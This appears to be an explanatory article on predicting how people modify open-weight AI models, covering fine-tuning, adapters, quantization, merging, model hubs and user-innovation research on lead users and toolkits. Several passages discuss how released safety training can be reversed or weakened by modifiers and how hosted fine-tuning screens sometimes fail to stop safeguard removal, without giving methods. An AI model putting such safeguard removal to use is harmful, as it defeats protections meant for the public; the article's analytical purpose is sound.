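# Predicting how downstream users will modify open-weight models, including their safeguards

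## Open-weight models and what their users can change

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Most well-known examples are large language models, which produce text, but developers also publish models for images, speech and robotics. Companies such as Alibaba, Google, Meta and DeepSeek release the originals, and other people publish altered versions. These include models with extra training in one profession's vocabulary, copies compressed to fit on a laptop, blends of two earlier variants, and copies that no longer refuse harmful requests. Once a developer has published a model, it cannot control how others change it or take the model back.

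Before releasing a model's weights, a developer who wants to know whether a safeguard will last has to guess what strangers will do with the model. Since the 1970s, economists and management scholars have studied user innovation, meaning the development or modification of products by people who expect to benefit from using them rather than selling them. Most of that work concerns physical goods and ordinary software, but the public record of modified models is now large enough to check how well the findings on user innovation apply to AI models.

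### Weights, base models and assistants

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying it through a long series of tables of numbers, with simple operations in between. These numbers, called weights or parameters, are set by training. A training program shows the network an example, measures the error in its prediction, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. The largest open model of the first seven months of 2026 had 2.78 trillion parameters, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes. Anyone with the file of weights, the code that specifies how the tables connect, and enough hardware can run the model.

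Users of open-weight models do not have the means to recreate them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Users therefore start from the released weights and modify them. This narrows the forecasting problem somewhat, since nearly everything they do is an operation on a file that the developer also has.

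Language models usually come in two versions. Pretraining, the long and expensive stage, teaches a network to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing, and the result is a base model. It continues whatever it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce five more questions, because lists of questions are a common kind of text. A second and much smaller round of training, on examples of requests and good responses, turns it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind that behaves like an assistant. Developers often publish both. Someone who wants a small change to a working assistant will start from the instruction-tuned version, while someone with plenty of data and firm ideas about behavior may prefer the base. The base model has usually had little safety training, so a developer that publishes it has already put out a version with few refusals to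 remove. (Confusingly, modifiers also use "base model" for whatever model they started from, instruction-tuned or not.)

### Hubs, cards and family trees

A model hub is a website where people upload and download models. The largest is Hugging Face. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it hosts more than 3 million models and has more than 18 million users.

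Each model there has its own page, which may include a model card, a document describing what the model is and how it performs. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed these cards so that users, developers and regulators could compare models on common terms. A later review, *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), lists the nine headings of the original format. They cover basic facts about the model, its intended use, the data its makers trained and tested it on, how they measured its performance, how the results vary between groups or conditions, and any ethical concerns or other warnings. "Intended use" comes closest to a forecast, but no heading covers the changes that a developer expects others to make.

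It is unclear how many models have a card. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analyzed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found cards for 67% of them, with a median length of 238 words. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, put the share with no documentation at over 60%. These figures conflict if they measure the same thing. Part of the gap may come from what counts as documentation, since Laufer and colleagues also found that cards drift toward templates and automatically generated text as one model is derived from another.

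Many uploaders also record which model they started from, so it is possible to draw a family tree. Laufer and colleagues give the example of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM that had 146 descendants when they took their snapshot. Eighteen were made directly from the original, of which five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantizations (both explained below). Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had derivatives of their own, yet the tree ran to five generations. The remaining 128 models all descended from those two, through choices made by people outside IBM.

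Trees like this leave a lot out. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models on the hub have a listed parent, so any count of a model's descendants is a minimum.

### Four ways to change a model

**Full fine-tuning** continues training a released model on new data and can change any of its parameters. A hospital might use its own anonymized notes, and a game studio might use dialogue. The method is flexible, but it takes a lot of storage and memory because it produces a complete new model as large as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft, 2021) reports that each fine-tuned copy of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, took 350 gigabytes to store and 1.2 terabytes of graphics memory to train.

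**Adapters** get around this. The modifier freezes the original weights and trains a small correction that sits beside them. In the design of Hu and colleagues, low-rank adaptation, the correction to a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns is the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the adapter's rank and is small. Their product has the same shape as W₀, so it can be added to W₀, but the modifier trains only r × (d + k) numbers instead of d × k.

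A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in language models, holds 16,777,216 parameters. A rank-16 adapter for it needs 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 parameters for each of its two matrices, A and B. The total is 131,072, or 0.78% of the original. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses rank 8, which halves the share to 0.39%.

An adapter can express only fairly simple corrections. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that these would usually be enough, and their tests supported the hypothesis. On a standard set of language-understanding tasks, a model called RoBERTa averaged 87.2 with 0.3 million trained parameters, against 86.4 in earlier published results from retraining all 125 million. For GPT-3, adapting only some of the matrices at rank 4 cut the file for each new version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customized versions then take about 354 gigabytes in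 total, instead of 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. An adapter works only with the original weights. A user can swap adapters in and out of one running model, or add BA into W₀ permanently and publish the result as an ordinary model.

**Quantization** stores each of a model's parameters in fewer bits. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each. To reduce a block of weights to 4 bits each, a program picks a scale for the block, divides each weight by it, and rounds the result to the nearest of the sixteen whole numbers from −8 to 7. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 is stored as 2 and used as 0.2 when the model runs. This shrinks the file to roughly a quarter of its size, so a model with 27 billion parameters goes from 54 gigabytes to about 13.5 and can run on a good desktop machine instead of a server. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026) lists a 1-bit model with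 27 billion parameters that takes up 3.9 gigabytes and runs on a laptop.

People who quantize a model normally want to preserve its behavior. But quantization changes every weight slightly, and nothing guarantees that the rounding errors will be harmless.

**Merging** combines several models without any further training. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtracted a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights and called the difference a task vector. It records what the fine-tuning changed. They then added the differences from several fine-tunes back onto the original. In the general form that *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) sets out, the merged weights M are

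M = W₀ + λ₁(W₁ − W₀) + λ₂(W₂ − W₀) + … + λₙ(Wₙ − W₀)

where W₀ is the base, W₁ to Wₙ are the fine-tuned models, and each λ sets how strongly one of them counts. Suppose a single weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.58 in a model tuned for medicine and 0.47 in one tuned for French. With both λ at 1, the merged value is 0.50 + 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.55. If the λ values add up to 1, the base cancels out and the formula becomes a plain weighted average of the fine-tuned models.

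Merging fine-tuned models works largely because fine-tunes for different tasks tend to push the weights in nearly unrelated directions, which limits how much the changes interfere with each other. Ilharco and colleagues merged pairs of image classifiers and kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate specialists. With eight tasks in one model, the best result was 91.2%. The models must share an architecture, and in practice they usually share a base model.

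Merging matters for prediction because users can combine models trained by people they have no connection to. In one test, Ilharco and colleagues found 427 compatible models on Hugging Face and used the best matches to improve their own slightly, from an average of 78.1 to 78.6 on four text tasks. They didn't need the other models' training data or anyone's permission. A merged model also has two or more parents, so the family tree is really a network, and a property that one modifier introduced can appear in a branch that never had it.

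### Safeguards that travel and safeguards that stay behind

Developers put safeguards in two different places, one of which is the weights themselves. In safety training, the developer trains the model on examples of declining harmful requests until it tends to decline new ones as well. This tendency is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and its knowledge of chemistry, so every copy of the weights includes it. For the same reason, all four kinds of modification can disturb it, even when the people making them aren't thinking about safety.

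Other safeguards operate outside the model. Filters, which are often smaller models themselves, screen requests and answers. Developers can also look for patterns of abuse across many conversations and ban accounts. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these measures depend on controlling access to the model, and no developer can apply them everywhere once the weights are public. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can still put filters around it, and many have commercial reasons to, but someone running the model on a private machine can skip them. Only safety training therefore reaches every user, and AISI says that anyone who has the weights can often reverse it easily.

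Events in June 2026 illustrate how hosted models differ from open-weight ones. The US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not verify its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer. It could do this because customers had used the models only by sending requests to computers that Anthropic controlled.

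A developer cannot switch off a model after publishing its weights. Deleting the files from a hub does not remove the copies people have already downloaded, and those copies can run without any connection to the developer. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. A license can forbid certain uses, and a court might enforce it against an identifiable company, but it does not stop an anonymous user from running the model on a private machine. Developers who favor openness accept that they cannot recall published weights. "Release is irreversible," Thinking Machines Lab wrote in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), soon after publishing weights of its own. This permanence is also much of the appeal of open weights. AISI lists among their benefits that a hospital or a small firm can build on a model that no provider can alter or withdraw.

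### Three predictions in one

Predicting how people will modify a model means predicting what modifications they will make, who will make them, and which ones will spread. A forecaster can predict one of these well and another badly.

The natural evidence for predicting what people will make from a model is what they made from similar models and what each technique costs. The mix of techniques varies a great deal with the original model. In *hf derivatives monthly*, a table of Hugging Face derivatives from mid-2026, adapters make up 97% of the derivatives of Black Forest Labs' image models, 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models and 34% for Meta's. Horwitz and colleagues found merging about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models. Such records are incomplete. For example, the table shows no merged models for any organization, almost certainly because of how its compilers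 counted. And when enough people have a model's weights, it is very likely that someone will make any change that is cheap and that anybody wants, so a forecast that someone will make it has limited value.

Download logs are poor evidence of who will modify a model, because an account name does not reveal whether its owner is a student, a hospital or a firm, or what the owner needed. Thinking Machines Lab argues that "the knowledge of what AI should do lives with the people doing the work". If that is true, a developer will find its likely modifiers by studying needs, through surveys, interviews and close attention to particular trades. It should also expect surprises about which modifiers matter. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's figures, reports that the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google, is a community account that republishes other developers' models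 in quantized and ready-to-tune form. Some modifiers never publish their work, and a developer can find them only by asking. Horwitz and colleagues note that companies and laboratories keep many more models in private than the public hubs hold.

Once a modification exists, measuring its spread requires tracking its downloads, further derivatives, and appearances in other people's products over time. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the adoption of open models, relies mainly on downloads and derivatives. Both measures are imperfect, because one automated system can download the same file thousands of times and copies passed directly between users aren't counted. But the differences in spread between models are far too large for measurement error to explain. According to Hugging Face figures reported by 华尔街见闻, 85.6% of the models on the hub have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime,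 and 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads.

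## Why users modify products, and who does it first

Research on user innovation distinguishes users, who expect to benefit from using a product, from manufacturers, who expect to benefit from selling it (von Hippel, *Democratizing Innovation*, 2005). A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own notes is a user, and a company that fine-tunes one to sell to hospitals is a manufacturer, even if they do the same technical work. A firm can be both a user and a manufacturer. Boeing manufactures aircraft, but when it builds a better metal-forming machine for its own factory, it is a user of machine tools, and the machine is a user innovation.

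User innovation also differs from customization by the maker. Pamela Morrison, John Roberts and von Hippel, an MIT professor, surveyed 102 Australian libraries with computerized catalogs. About 30% said the manufacturer had heavily customized their system during installation, which is a service the library bought. Only the 26% that had altered the hardware or software themselves, far beyond the adjustments the manufacturer allowed for, count as user innovators. By the same standard, someone who trains an adapter for a language model is a user innovator, but someone who only changes a setting or writes the model a long instruction is not.

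### Why users don't just buy what they need

Users modify products partly because they want different things. Manufacturers usually sort customers into a few segments and design one product for each. Von Hippel cites a review of fifteen market-segmentation studies, which divided customers into 5.5 segments on average and left 46% of the variation in what customers wanted within the segments. The libraries' modifications also varied, with only 14 of 39 resembling any other in function. One library programmed its catalog to give directions to the shelves because its books were scattered across several buildings.

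A manufacturer that wanted to serve such a need would first have to learn about it, which can be expensive. Von Hippel calls information "sticky" when it costs a lot to transfer it to the person who needs it in a usable form. Sometimes the people who have the knowledge can't put it into words, or the recipient lacks the background to absorb it. Often nobody knows in advance which detail will matter. In one case that von Hippel studied with Marcie Tyre, engineers built a machine that used a camera to place chips on circuit boards. It worked in their laboratory but failed in the customer's factory, because some of the factory's boards were yellow and all the samples had been green. The factory staff knew that the colors varied but hadn't mentioned it because they didn't know it was relevant, and the engineers hadn't thought to ask.

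If information is sticky, or hard to transfer, people should innovate mostly with what they already know. A study of scientific instruments by William Riggs and von Hippel is consistent with this. Users had developed 82% of the 17 improvements that let an instrument do something new, but only 13% of the 24 that made it more convenient or reliable. Profits could also explain that pattern if new functions earned manufacturers less than the other improvements did. Susumu Ogawa therefore controlled for expected profit in a study of 24 inventory-management innovations at a Japanese convenience-store chain and its equipment supplier. He found that the store chain did more of the need-related design itself when information about the need was stickier.

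Even a manufacturer that understands a need perfectly may decline to serve it, because it has to spread development costs over many buyers. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Innovation by User Communities* describes meetings where manufacturers ask customers what to build next. Company representatives therefore look for specifications that many customers would accept, and urge everyone to compromise.

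Modifying a product can cost users far less than waiting for its manufacturer to do it. Sarah Slaughter studied 34 innovations in the use of stressed-skin panels, which are sandwiches of plywood and foam that form a house's outer walls. Home builders, who use the panels, had developed 82% of the innovations. One builder needed to run wires through the foam, so he fixed an electrically heated wire to a pole and melted a channel, which took an hour and cost $40. On average, the builders' solutions cost $153 and took half a day. Waiting for a manufacturer to make and deliver a panel with the same solution would have cost an average of $12,367 in construction delays, before any charge for the panel.

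### The innovate-or-buy model

Von Hippel and Carliss Baldwin built a small model of this choice. Suppose a problem takes h hours to solve at an hourly wage W, so the work costs Wh whether a user or a manufacturer does it. Solving the problem alone costs a user only Wh, so the user will never pay a manufacturer more than that for a solution. The manufacturer also has a fixed cost T for entering the business, such as the cost of drafting a general contract, and a cost t for each customer, such as the cost of adapting that contract.

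If N users share the problem and each pays the highest acceptable price, the manufacturer's profit is

N × Wh − Wh − T − N × t

which is positive only when

N > (Wh + T) / (Wh − t)

In von Hippel's example, T is ten times the cost of the work and t is a quarter of that cost. The right-hand side is then 11 / 0.75, or about 14.7, so a manufacturer will serve a need only if at least 15 users share it. If there are any transaction costs, a need that only one user has always falls below the threshold.

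In a hypothetical case, four hospitals want a language model that can read the abbreviations in their region's old patient records. Preparing the data, training an adapter and checking it takes 100 hours at $80 an hour, or $8,000. A supplier would have to spend the same $8,000, plus $60,000 on contracts, insurance and formal testing, and another $2,000 per hospital. Each hospital would pay at most the $8,000 it would cost to do the work itself, which leaves the supplier $6,000 per customer to cover $68,000 in fixed costs. The supplier therefore needs twelve customers to break even. With four, it could collect at most $32,000 against costs of $76,000. Any hospital that values the result at more than $8,000 will do the work itself, and if all four do, they will spend a total of $32,000 doing the same work four times.

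If better tools cut the work to 40 hours, or $3,200, and the supplier's other costs stay the same, the threshold rises to 53 customers. At 25 hours the work costs $2,000, the same as the per-customer cost, and no number of customers is enough. So under this model, more modification moves from suppliers to users as it gets cheaper. This assumes contracts and testing don't get cheaper at the same rate, which seems plausible where the supplier's main costs are legal.

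The model assumes that users can hire the same skills as manufacturers and that they never share their solutions, though users plainly do share them on model hubs. It also counts only money. In a survey of 684 contributors to open-source software, 58% said that needing the code was one of their three main reasons for writing it, but 45% named intellectual stimulation and 41% named improving their skills. People who enjoy the work will take on projects even when the model predicts that they won't.

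### How many users modify things

Democratizing Innovation collects eight surveys that asked users whether they had modified a product or built one for their own use.

| Product | Sample | Share who had |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe-hanger hardware | 74 installation firms | 36% |
| Equipment for four extreme sports | 197 club members | 32% |
| Library information systems | 102 Australian libraries | 26% |
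| Circuit-board design software | 136 user firms | 24.3% |
| Surgical equipment | 261 surgeons at German university clinics | 22% |
| Mountain-biking equipment | 291 bikers in one region | 19.2% |
| Security features of Apache web server software | 131 technically skilled webmasters | 19.1% |
| Outdoor consumer products | 153 recipients of mail-order catalogs | 9.8% |

(The book's own table gives 37.8% for extreme sports, but that was the survey's response rate. The text of the book gives 32%.)

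Von Hippel warns that these rates are too high to apply to users in general. People who have modified something are more likely to answer a questionnaire about modifying things. The samples also consist mostly of people who care a lot about the product, such as university surgeons and members of specialist sports clubs. The catalog recipients, who had shown the least commitment, had the lowest rate, even though they were asked about the widest range of goods.

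Later surveys used nationally representative samples and found far less. Von Hippel (2017), in *Free Innovation*, reports the share of adults who had developed or modified a product for personal or family use in the previous three years:

| Country | Sample | Share who had |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1,173 | 6.1% |
| Canada | 2,021 | 5.6% |
| Finland | 993 | 5.4% |
| United States | 1,992 | 5.2% |
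| Japan | 2,000 | 3.7% |
| South Korea | 10,821 | 1.5% |

Part of the drop comes from stricter counting, since these surveys excluded anything people made for their jobs and counted modifications only if they improved on the function of products already for sale. Most of the rest is probably due to who was in the sample. The small percentages still amount to more than 24 million people across the six countries. Their projects were modest, with each person's most recent one taking an average of 14.7 days and $1,065 in materials in the United States, and 4.8 days and £101 in Britain.

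A developer that wants a base rate for its own model has to decide which of these groups its downloaders resemble. Someone who downloads many gigabytes of parameters has shown more interest than someone who receives a catalog, which is a reason to use the higher figures. But some downloads are automated, and many people only want to run the model unmodified, so multiplying a download count by 20% would not give a meaningful estimate of how many users modify it.

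### Lead users

Modification isn't spread evenly among users. Von Hippel's explanation is that most of it, and most of what other people later want, comes from lead users. A lead user meets two conditions:

1. The user is ahead of an important trend, and so has needs now that many others in the market will have later.
2. The user expects a large benefit from a solution.

Expecting a large benefit, the second condition, gives users a reason to innovate. Having a need before the market meets it, the first condition, makes what they build useful to others. A user can easily meet only one of these conditions. For example, an animation studio and an amateur animator may both need video-editing tools that don't exist yet, but the studio stands to gain much more from them.

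According to Herstatt and von Hippel, lead users come before every category of adopter because they have the need before any firm sells a version of the product. An early adopter is among the first to take up a product that somebody already offers, such as a person who downloads a new model on its first day and runs it unchanged. Being an expert doesn't make someone a lead user either, since skill isn't part of the definition. A nurse with an unusual need might be a lead user without being able to write code.

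The definition of a lead user doesn't require good intentions either, so a lead user may want something the developer considers harmful. Someone who wants a model for fraud may expect a large benefit, but they are a lead user only if others will come to share their need.

### Tests of the theory

The first test concerned software for designing printed circuit boards. In *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products*, Urban and von Hippel (1988) asked experts where the field was heading and were told that it was moving toward more circuitry on each board. They then surveyed 136 people at firms that used such software. To place each firm on the trend, they asked about the number of layers in its boards, the width of its lines and its use of newer, smaller components. To estimate expected benefit, they asked how satisfied the firm was with existing software, when it had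 first adopted such software, how innovative it considered itself, and whether it had built its own system.

A cluster analysis, which groups similar respondents, split the sample into 38 lead users and 98 others. Of the lead users, 87% had built their own system, compared with 1% of the others. This is the theory's best-known result, but it is weaker than it looks because having built a system was one of the variables used to form the clusters. It also separated them more sharply than any other variable, so a large gap was almost guaranteed.

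The second half of the study is more informative. In a group session, experts from five lead-user firms designed an improved system using only features that at least one of them had already put into practice. Users then compared a description of it, without knowing where it came from, with their current system, the best commercial product and a specialized design for curved boards, which the researchers included to catch respondents who would approve of anything new. The lead users' concept was the first choice of 78.6% of respondents, and respondents preferred it to the best commercial product even at twice the price. Ordinary users also preferred it to the alternatives, though they rated it somewhat lower than lead users did. The study didn't include a rival concept from a group of ordinary users, so it can't separate the value of asking lead users from the value of asking any five knowledgeable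 customers.

Franke, von Hippel and Schreier (2005), in *Finding commercially attractive user innovations*, avoided the circularity by measuring the two conditions separately from innovation itself. They surveyed 456 kite surfers. The sport was moving toward higher, longer and more difficult jumps, so they used jumping ability to measure how far ahead a rider was. They measured expected benefit with questions about unmet needs and dissatisfaction. The two measures were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.14. In all, 140 riders reported an idea for new or better equipment. Six kite equipment professionals judged the descriptions, accepted 88 as meaningful innovations and rated how attractive they were.

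Riders who expected a large benefit were more likely to innovate, but their innovations were no more attractive than other people's. Riders ahead of the trend produced more attractive innovations, as the theory predicts, and were also more likely to innovate, which the theory had not predicted. Franke and colleagues suggest that manufacturers rarely offer what people at the front of a trend need, so those people have to make it themselves. Technical expertise and helpful contacts in the sport also raised the chance of innovating.

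The findings warrant caution for several reasons. The sample leaned toward keen riders, who averaged 64 days a year on the water. Many of the "innovations" were only ideas, since about 46% of riders with an idea had only imagined a solution or drawn up a plan. The judges barely agreed about which ideas were outstanding (a kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Expertise is not part of the definition, but it overlapped heavily with being ahead of the trend (a squared correlation of 0.48), so the two are hard to separate in practice.

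The library survey supports the theory. Four variables (leading-edge status, incentive to modify, in-house skill and access to outside suppliers) correctly classified 88% of the libraries as innovators or non-innovators. Guessing that no library had innovated would have been right for 74% of them.

### What the theory predicts for open weights

Users modify products when they can't buy what they need, which can happen with language models for several reasons. A specialized need may have too few customers. A local need, such as a town's dialect or a firm's house style, depends on information that is tedious to explain to an outsider. A private need may require data the user can't share. Finally, the developer may refuse to serve a need. In the first three cases, modification tends to involve small groups, since a supplier would step in if enough customers wanted the same thing and could share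 what they know. A developer that refuses won't supply the product however many people want it. Refused needs can therefore be both common and unserved, which makes them the most likely source of modifications with a large audience.

The theory fits fine-tunes and adapters better than it fits quantization. Fine-tunes and adapters mostly add something new that depends on knowing the need. In their instrument study, Riggs and von Hippel found that users made this kind of change, while manufacturers made existing instruments more convenient to use. Quantization resembles the manufacturers' work because it makes an existing model more convenient to run, yet community accounts produce quantized copies in great numbers. One likely reason is that quantizing takes so little effort that people will do it for very little benefit. Another is that a redistributor who quantizes hundreds of models isn't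 really acting as a user of any of them.

Hospitals have many of the traits that lead users to innovate, including private data, local habits and a lot to gain. They lack one of the usual advantages of in-house work, which is that a failure hurts only the user, because a hospital's failures hurt patients. In Christian Lüthje's survey of German surgeons, those who worried about liability were markedly less likely to innovate. The theory therefore predicts that hospitals will modify models for paperwork sooner than for treatment decisions, and that hospitals with technical staff will go first. Since the data are private, an outside forecaster may never see the results.

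Consumer surveys suggest that people modify products even without a commercial reason, which the innovate-or-buy model, taken literally, would not predict. When von Hippel and his colleagues grouped 408 household innovators in Finland by motive, the largest group, at 43%, expected most of their reward from the fun and learning of the work. Only 9% belonged to the group whose strongest motive was selling. A hobbyist who wants a model to write convincing villains also has no commercial reason to modify it, but can easily test each version by writing with it. Hobbyists should therefore produce many small modifications, and an analysis of commercial demand will miss most of them. If the original model refuses to write cruelty of any kind, some hobbyists who only want to write better fiction will weaken its safety training.

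The theory doesn't cover a firm that sells fine-tuned models, at least for the models it sells. For those, the firm is a manufacturer using someone else's model as raw material. It will probably look for needs with enough paying customers, though it may require fewer customers than the original developer would if it already has contracts and a reputation in the trade. If the same firm tunes a model to answer its own staff's questions, that is user innovation. The two derivatives could look identical on a model hub, so a forecaster who treats every derivative as a sign of a user's need will misread many of them.

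A criminal who wants to commit fraud with a model, rather than sell it, is a user in the strict sense. Such a criminal has reasons to modify the model alone, since the benefit may be large, the developer refuses to help, and hiring a specialist is risky when neither side can enforce a contract. But the kite surfers who innovated also tended to have technical skill and knowledgeable friends, and a fraudster may have neither. If somebody else has already published a model without refusals, perhaps to help novelists write villains, downloading it is easier than making one. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect that the people who do harm with modified models are the same people who modify them.

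### Can anyone recognize a lead user in advance?

One objection is that it seems possible to establish only afterwards that someone was "ahead of an important trend". Plenty of people have unusual needs, and most of those needs stay unusual. If researchers call someone a lead user only once the market has followed, the theory can't be proved wrong and can't forecast anything. *Users as innovators*, by Trott, Van Der Duin and Hartmann, finds conceptual, methodological and empirical weaknesses in the lead-user concept, and repeats an earlier observation that users did not develop the most radical innovations of the preceding 35 years. Von Hippel also co-wrote most of the tests described here.

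The objection is partly right. Urban and von Hippel concede that choosing the trend depends on an analyst's judgment, and that when lead users like a product and others don't, the others may come to like it later or may never do so. They propose some signs for telling these cases apart, such as whether more expert users like the product more, but they did not follow the market to see whether the signs worked. In kite surfing, the researchers deliberately picked a sport with a clear, measurable trend, so their success there is weak evidence about fields where people disagree on where the trend is heading.

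However, a researcher can name a trend first and then measure where people stand on it. *Measuring Lead Userness* (Paulus, 2025) offers a 30-item questionnaire for this, with separate scores for being ahead and for expecting a benefit, after finding that earlier studies had measured these inconsistently. Researchers can also find candidates by asking people with a strong interest in a subject to name someone who knows more than they do, then asking the people named the same question. *Searching for Lead User Innovations* calls this technique pyramiding. For open weights, a trend such as running larger models on cheaper hardware is about as easy to measure as circuit density was. It is much harder to predict whether people will want more or less companionship from chatbots in five years.

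Even with a well-chosen trend, the method shows which users are more likely to innovate but doesn't identify the individuals who will. Only 26 of the 456 riders in the kite-surfing study had produced a highly attractive innovation. The model correctly classified 94.2% of riders by whether they had produced one, but predicting that none had would have been about as accurate.

A developer may not need to identify individuals, though. When two managers at library-software companies reviewed the 39 modifications in the Australian survey, they said their firms had usually known about the need already. They learned something new from only 10 to 20% of the modifications. Suppliers of circuit-board software were worse at predicting how customers would act on their needs. They told Urban and von Hippel that in-house development would be rare because it was so expensive, but 23% of the firms had done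 it, and one had put in more than 25 person-years of work. A model developer can probably predict modifications better from the requests it has already turned down than from its own sense of what users would find worth the effort.

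## Toolkits that make modification easier

How much effort a modification takes depends on the available tools, which manufacturers sometimes supply. In 2002, von Hippel and Ralph Katz described the general idea of a toolkit: a set of design, prototyping and testing tools that lets users create their own version of a product without the maker's technical skill. A manufacturer that offers a toolkit stops trying to understand every customer's needs in detail. It lets users do the part of the design that depends on those needs and does the rest itself.

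Custom computer chips are the classic example. Customers used to describe the chip they wanted, wait for the manufacturer's engineers to design it, test an expensive prototype and send it back with a list of faults. In 1980, Carver Mead and Lynn Conway worked out how to split the job so that manufacturers could use their deep knowledge of fabrication to design standard transistors, and customers, who knew what the chip was for, could decide how to connect them. Von Hippel reports that toolkits cut development time by two-thirds or more for chips of similar complexity, and that sales of chips designed this way passed $15 billion in 2000.

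Fine-tuning divides the work in much the same way. The developer has already chosen the architecture and paid for the pretraining, and a software library supplies the training procedure. The modifier uses their knowledge of what is needed to provide examples of what the model should do.

### How well the tools fit the theory

According to von Hippel, a good toolkit lets users go through complete cycles of trial and error, covers the designs they want, takes little training to use, includes ready-made modules, and produces designs that the manufacturer can make without reworking them. Tools for modifying AI models have most of these five properties, though not always in the form he had in mind.

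Trial and error matters because people learn what they need partly by seeing what they got. Von Hippel gives the example of a car buyer who picks wide tires from a list of options and learns on delivery that the car no longer fits in the garage. Fine-tuning tools make such mistakes much easier to catch and reverse. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide to the company's hosted service, advises customers to set up tests before training and to hold back some examples for testing. The service saves a usable copy of the model after each pass through the data and keeps the last three, so a customer can return to an earlier copy if the model starts memorizing its examples. A failed attempt with an adapter is even easier to undo, since the modifier can delete the adapter and still have the original model.

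But the tests cover only what the modifier thought to test. A clinic that tunes a model to write appointment letters will check the letters, but probably not whether the model still refuses to help someone make a poison. The clinic could therefore weaken the safety training and never find out.

These tools vary a lot in ease of use. OpenAI accepts as few as 10 fine-tuning examples, recommends starting with 50, and lets customers upload the file through a web page. Users of Tinker, a hosted service for fine-tuning open-weight models, write their own training code in Python, while the company behind it, Thinking Machines, runs the hardware. VentureBeat contrasts this arrangement with drag-and-drop tools. The Decoder reports that switching models requires editing a single string in the code. None of these tools makes it easy to assemble good examples, but according to the theory, that task would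 stay with the user.

Chip toolkits include libraries of standard circuits. The nearest equivalents for open-weight models are other people's models and ready-made training methods, such as those in the open library that Thinking Machines released alongside Tinker. A model made with merging software consists entirely of existing parts. *Policy or Community?* (Kang, Lin and Hwang, 2026) describes a marketplace for image models where users can combine two uploaded models on the site, without hardware of their own. But no one guarantees the quality of the parts. A stranger's adapter may come with no documentation, and merging software will average two compatible models even if the result is poor.

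An adapter in a common format runs in the same software as the model it modifies, and developers often arrange for that software to be ready early. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* lists four widely used programs that could run Inkling, a model with about a trillion parameters, on the day it came out. The comparison with chips fails here, which matters for safeguards. A chip manufacturer can look at a customer's design and decline to make it, but someone modifying published weights doesn't need a manufacturer because training produces a file that is ready to use.

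### Who sets the solution space

Von Hippel uses the term "solution space" for the range of designs that a toolkit allows. It can be small, as it is for eyeglasses, where the buyer pairs a frame from one list with a lens from another. It can also be enormous, as it is for chips, where customers can connect the logic in any way they like but can't design other kinds of products. In both cases the limits come from the production system, and the manufacturer controls them.

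Hosted fine-tuning keeps this arrangement. The customer uploads examples, the host trains the model on its own computers, and the customer sends requests to the resulting model without receiving its weights. The host decides which models to offer. OpenAI's guide lists three for supervised fine-tuning, all from the GPT-4.1 family, although the company was selling GPT-6 models by late 2026.

A host can also restrict what customers teach a model. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, from the time of GPT-4, describes two automatic checks. Before training, the service scans the customer's examples for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and cancels the job if it finds material above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful. Customers can't change the thresholds. OpenAI tests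 finished models in 13 categories, blocks any model that fails too often in one of them, and tells the customer which category it was.

These checks sometimes miss harmful fine-tuning and sometimes block harmless projects. Work summarized by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI showed that early screening did not reliably stop people from fine-tuning away a hosted model's safeguards. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a customer training on questions about data analysis reported that the same examples and settings had passed the checks once and then failed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence. Users in another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, complained that the service had rejected clean data without a useful explanation. Forum complaints can't show how common this is, but they suggest why a business with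 a harmless project might prefer published weights. With a hosted service, it could spend months preparing data and then find that the rules had changed.

The host can also close the toolkit. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 it cut off organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires their base models, which it will do for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027. By contrast, someone who trained an adapter for an open-weight model can keep using it for as long as someone keeps the files.

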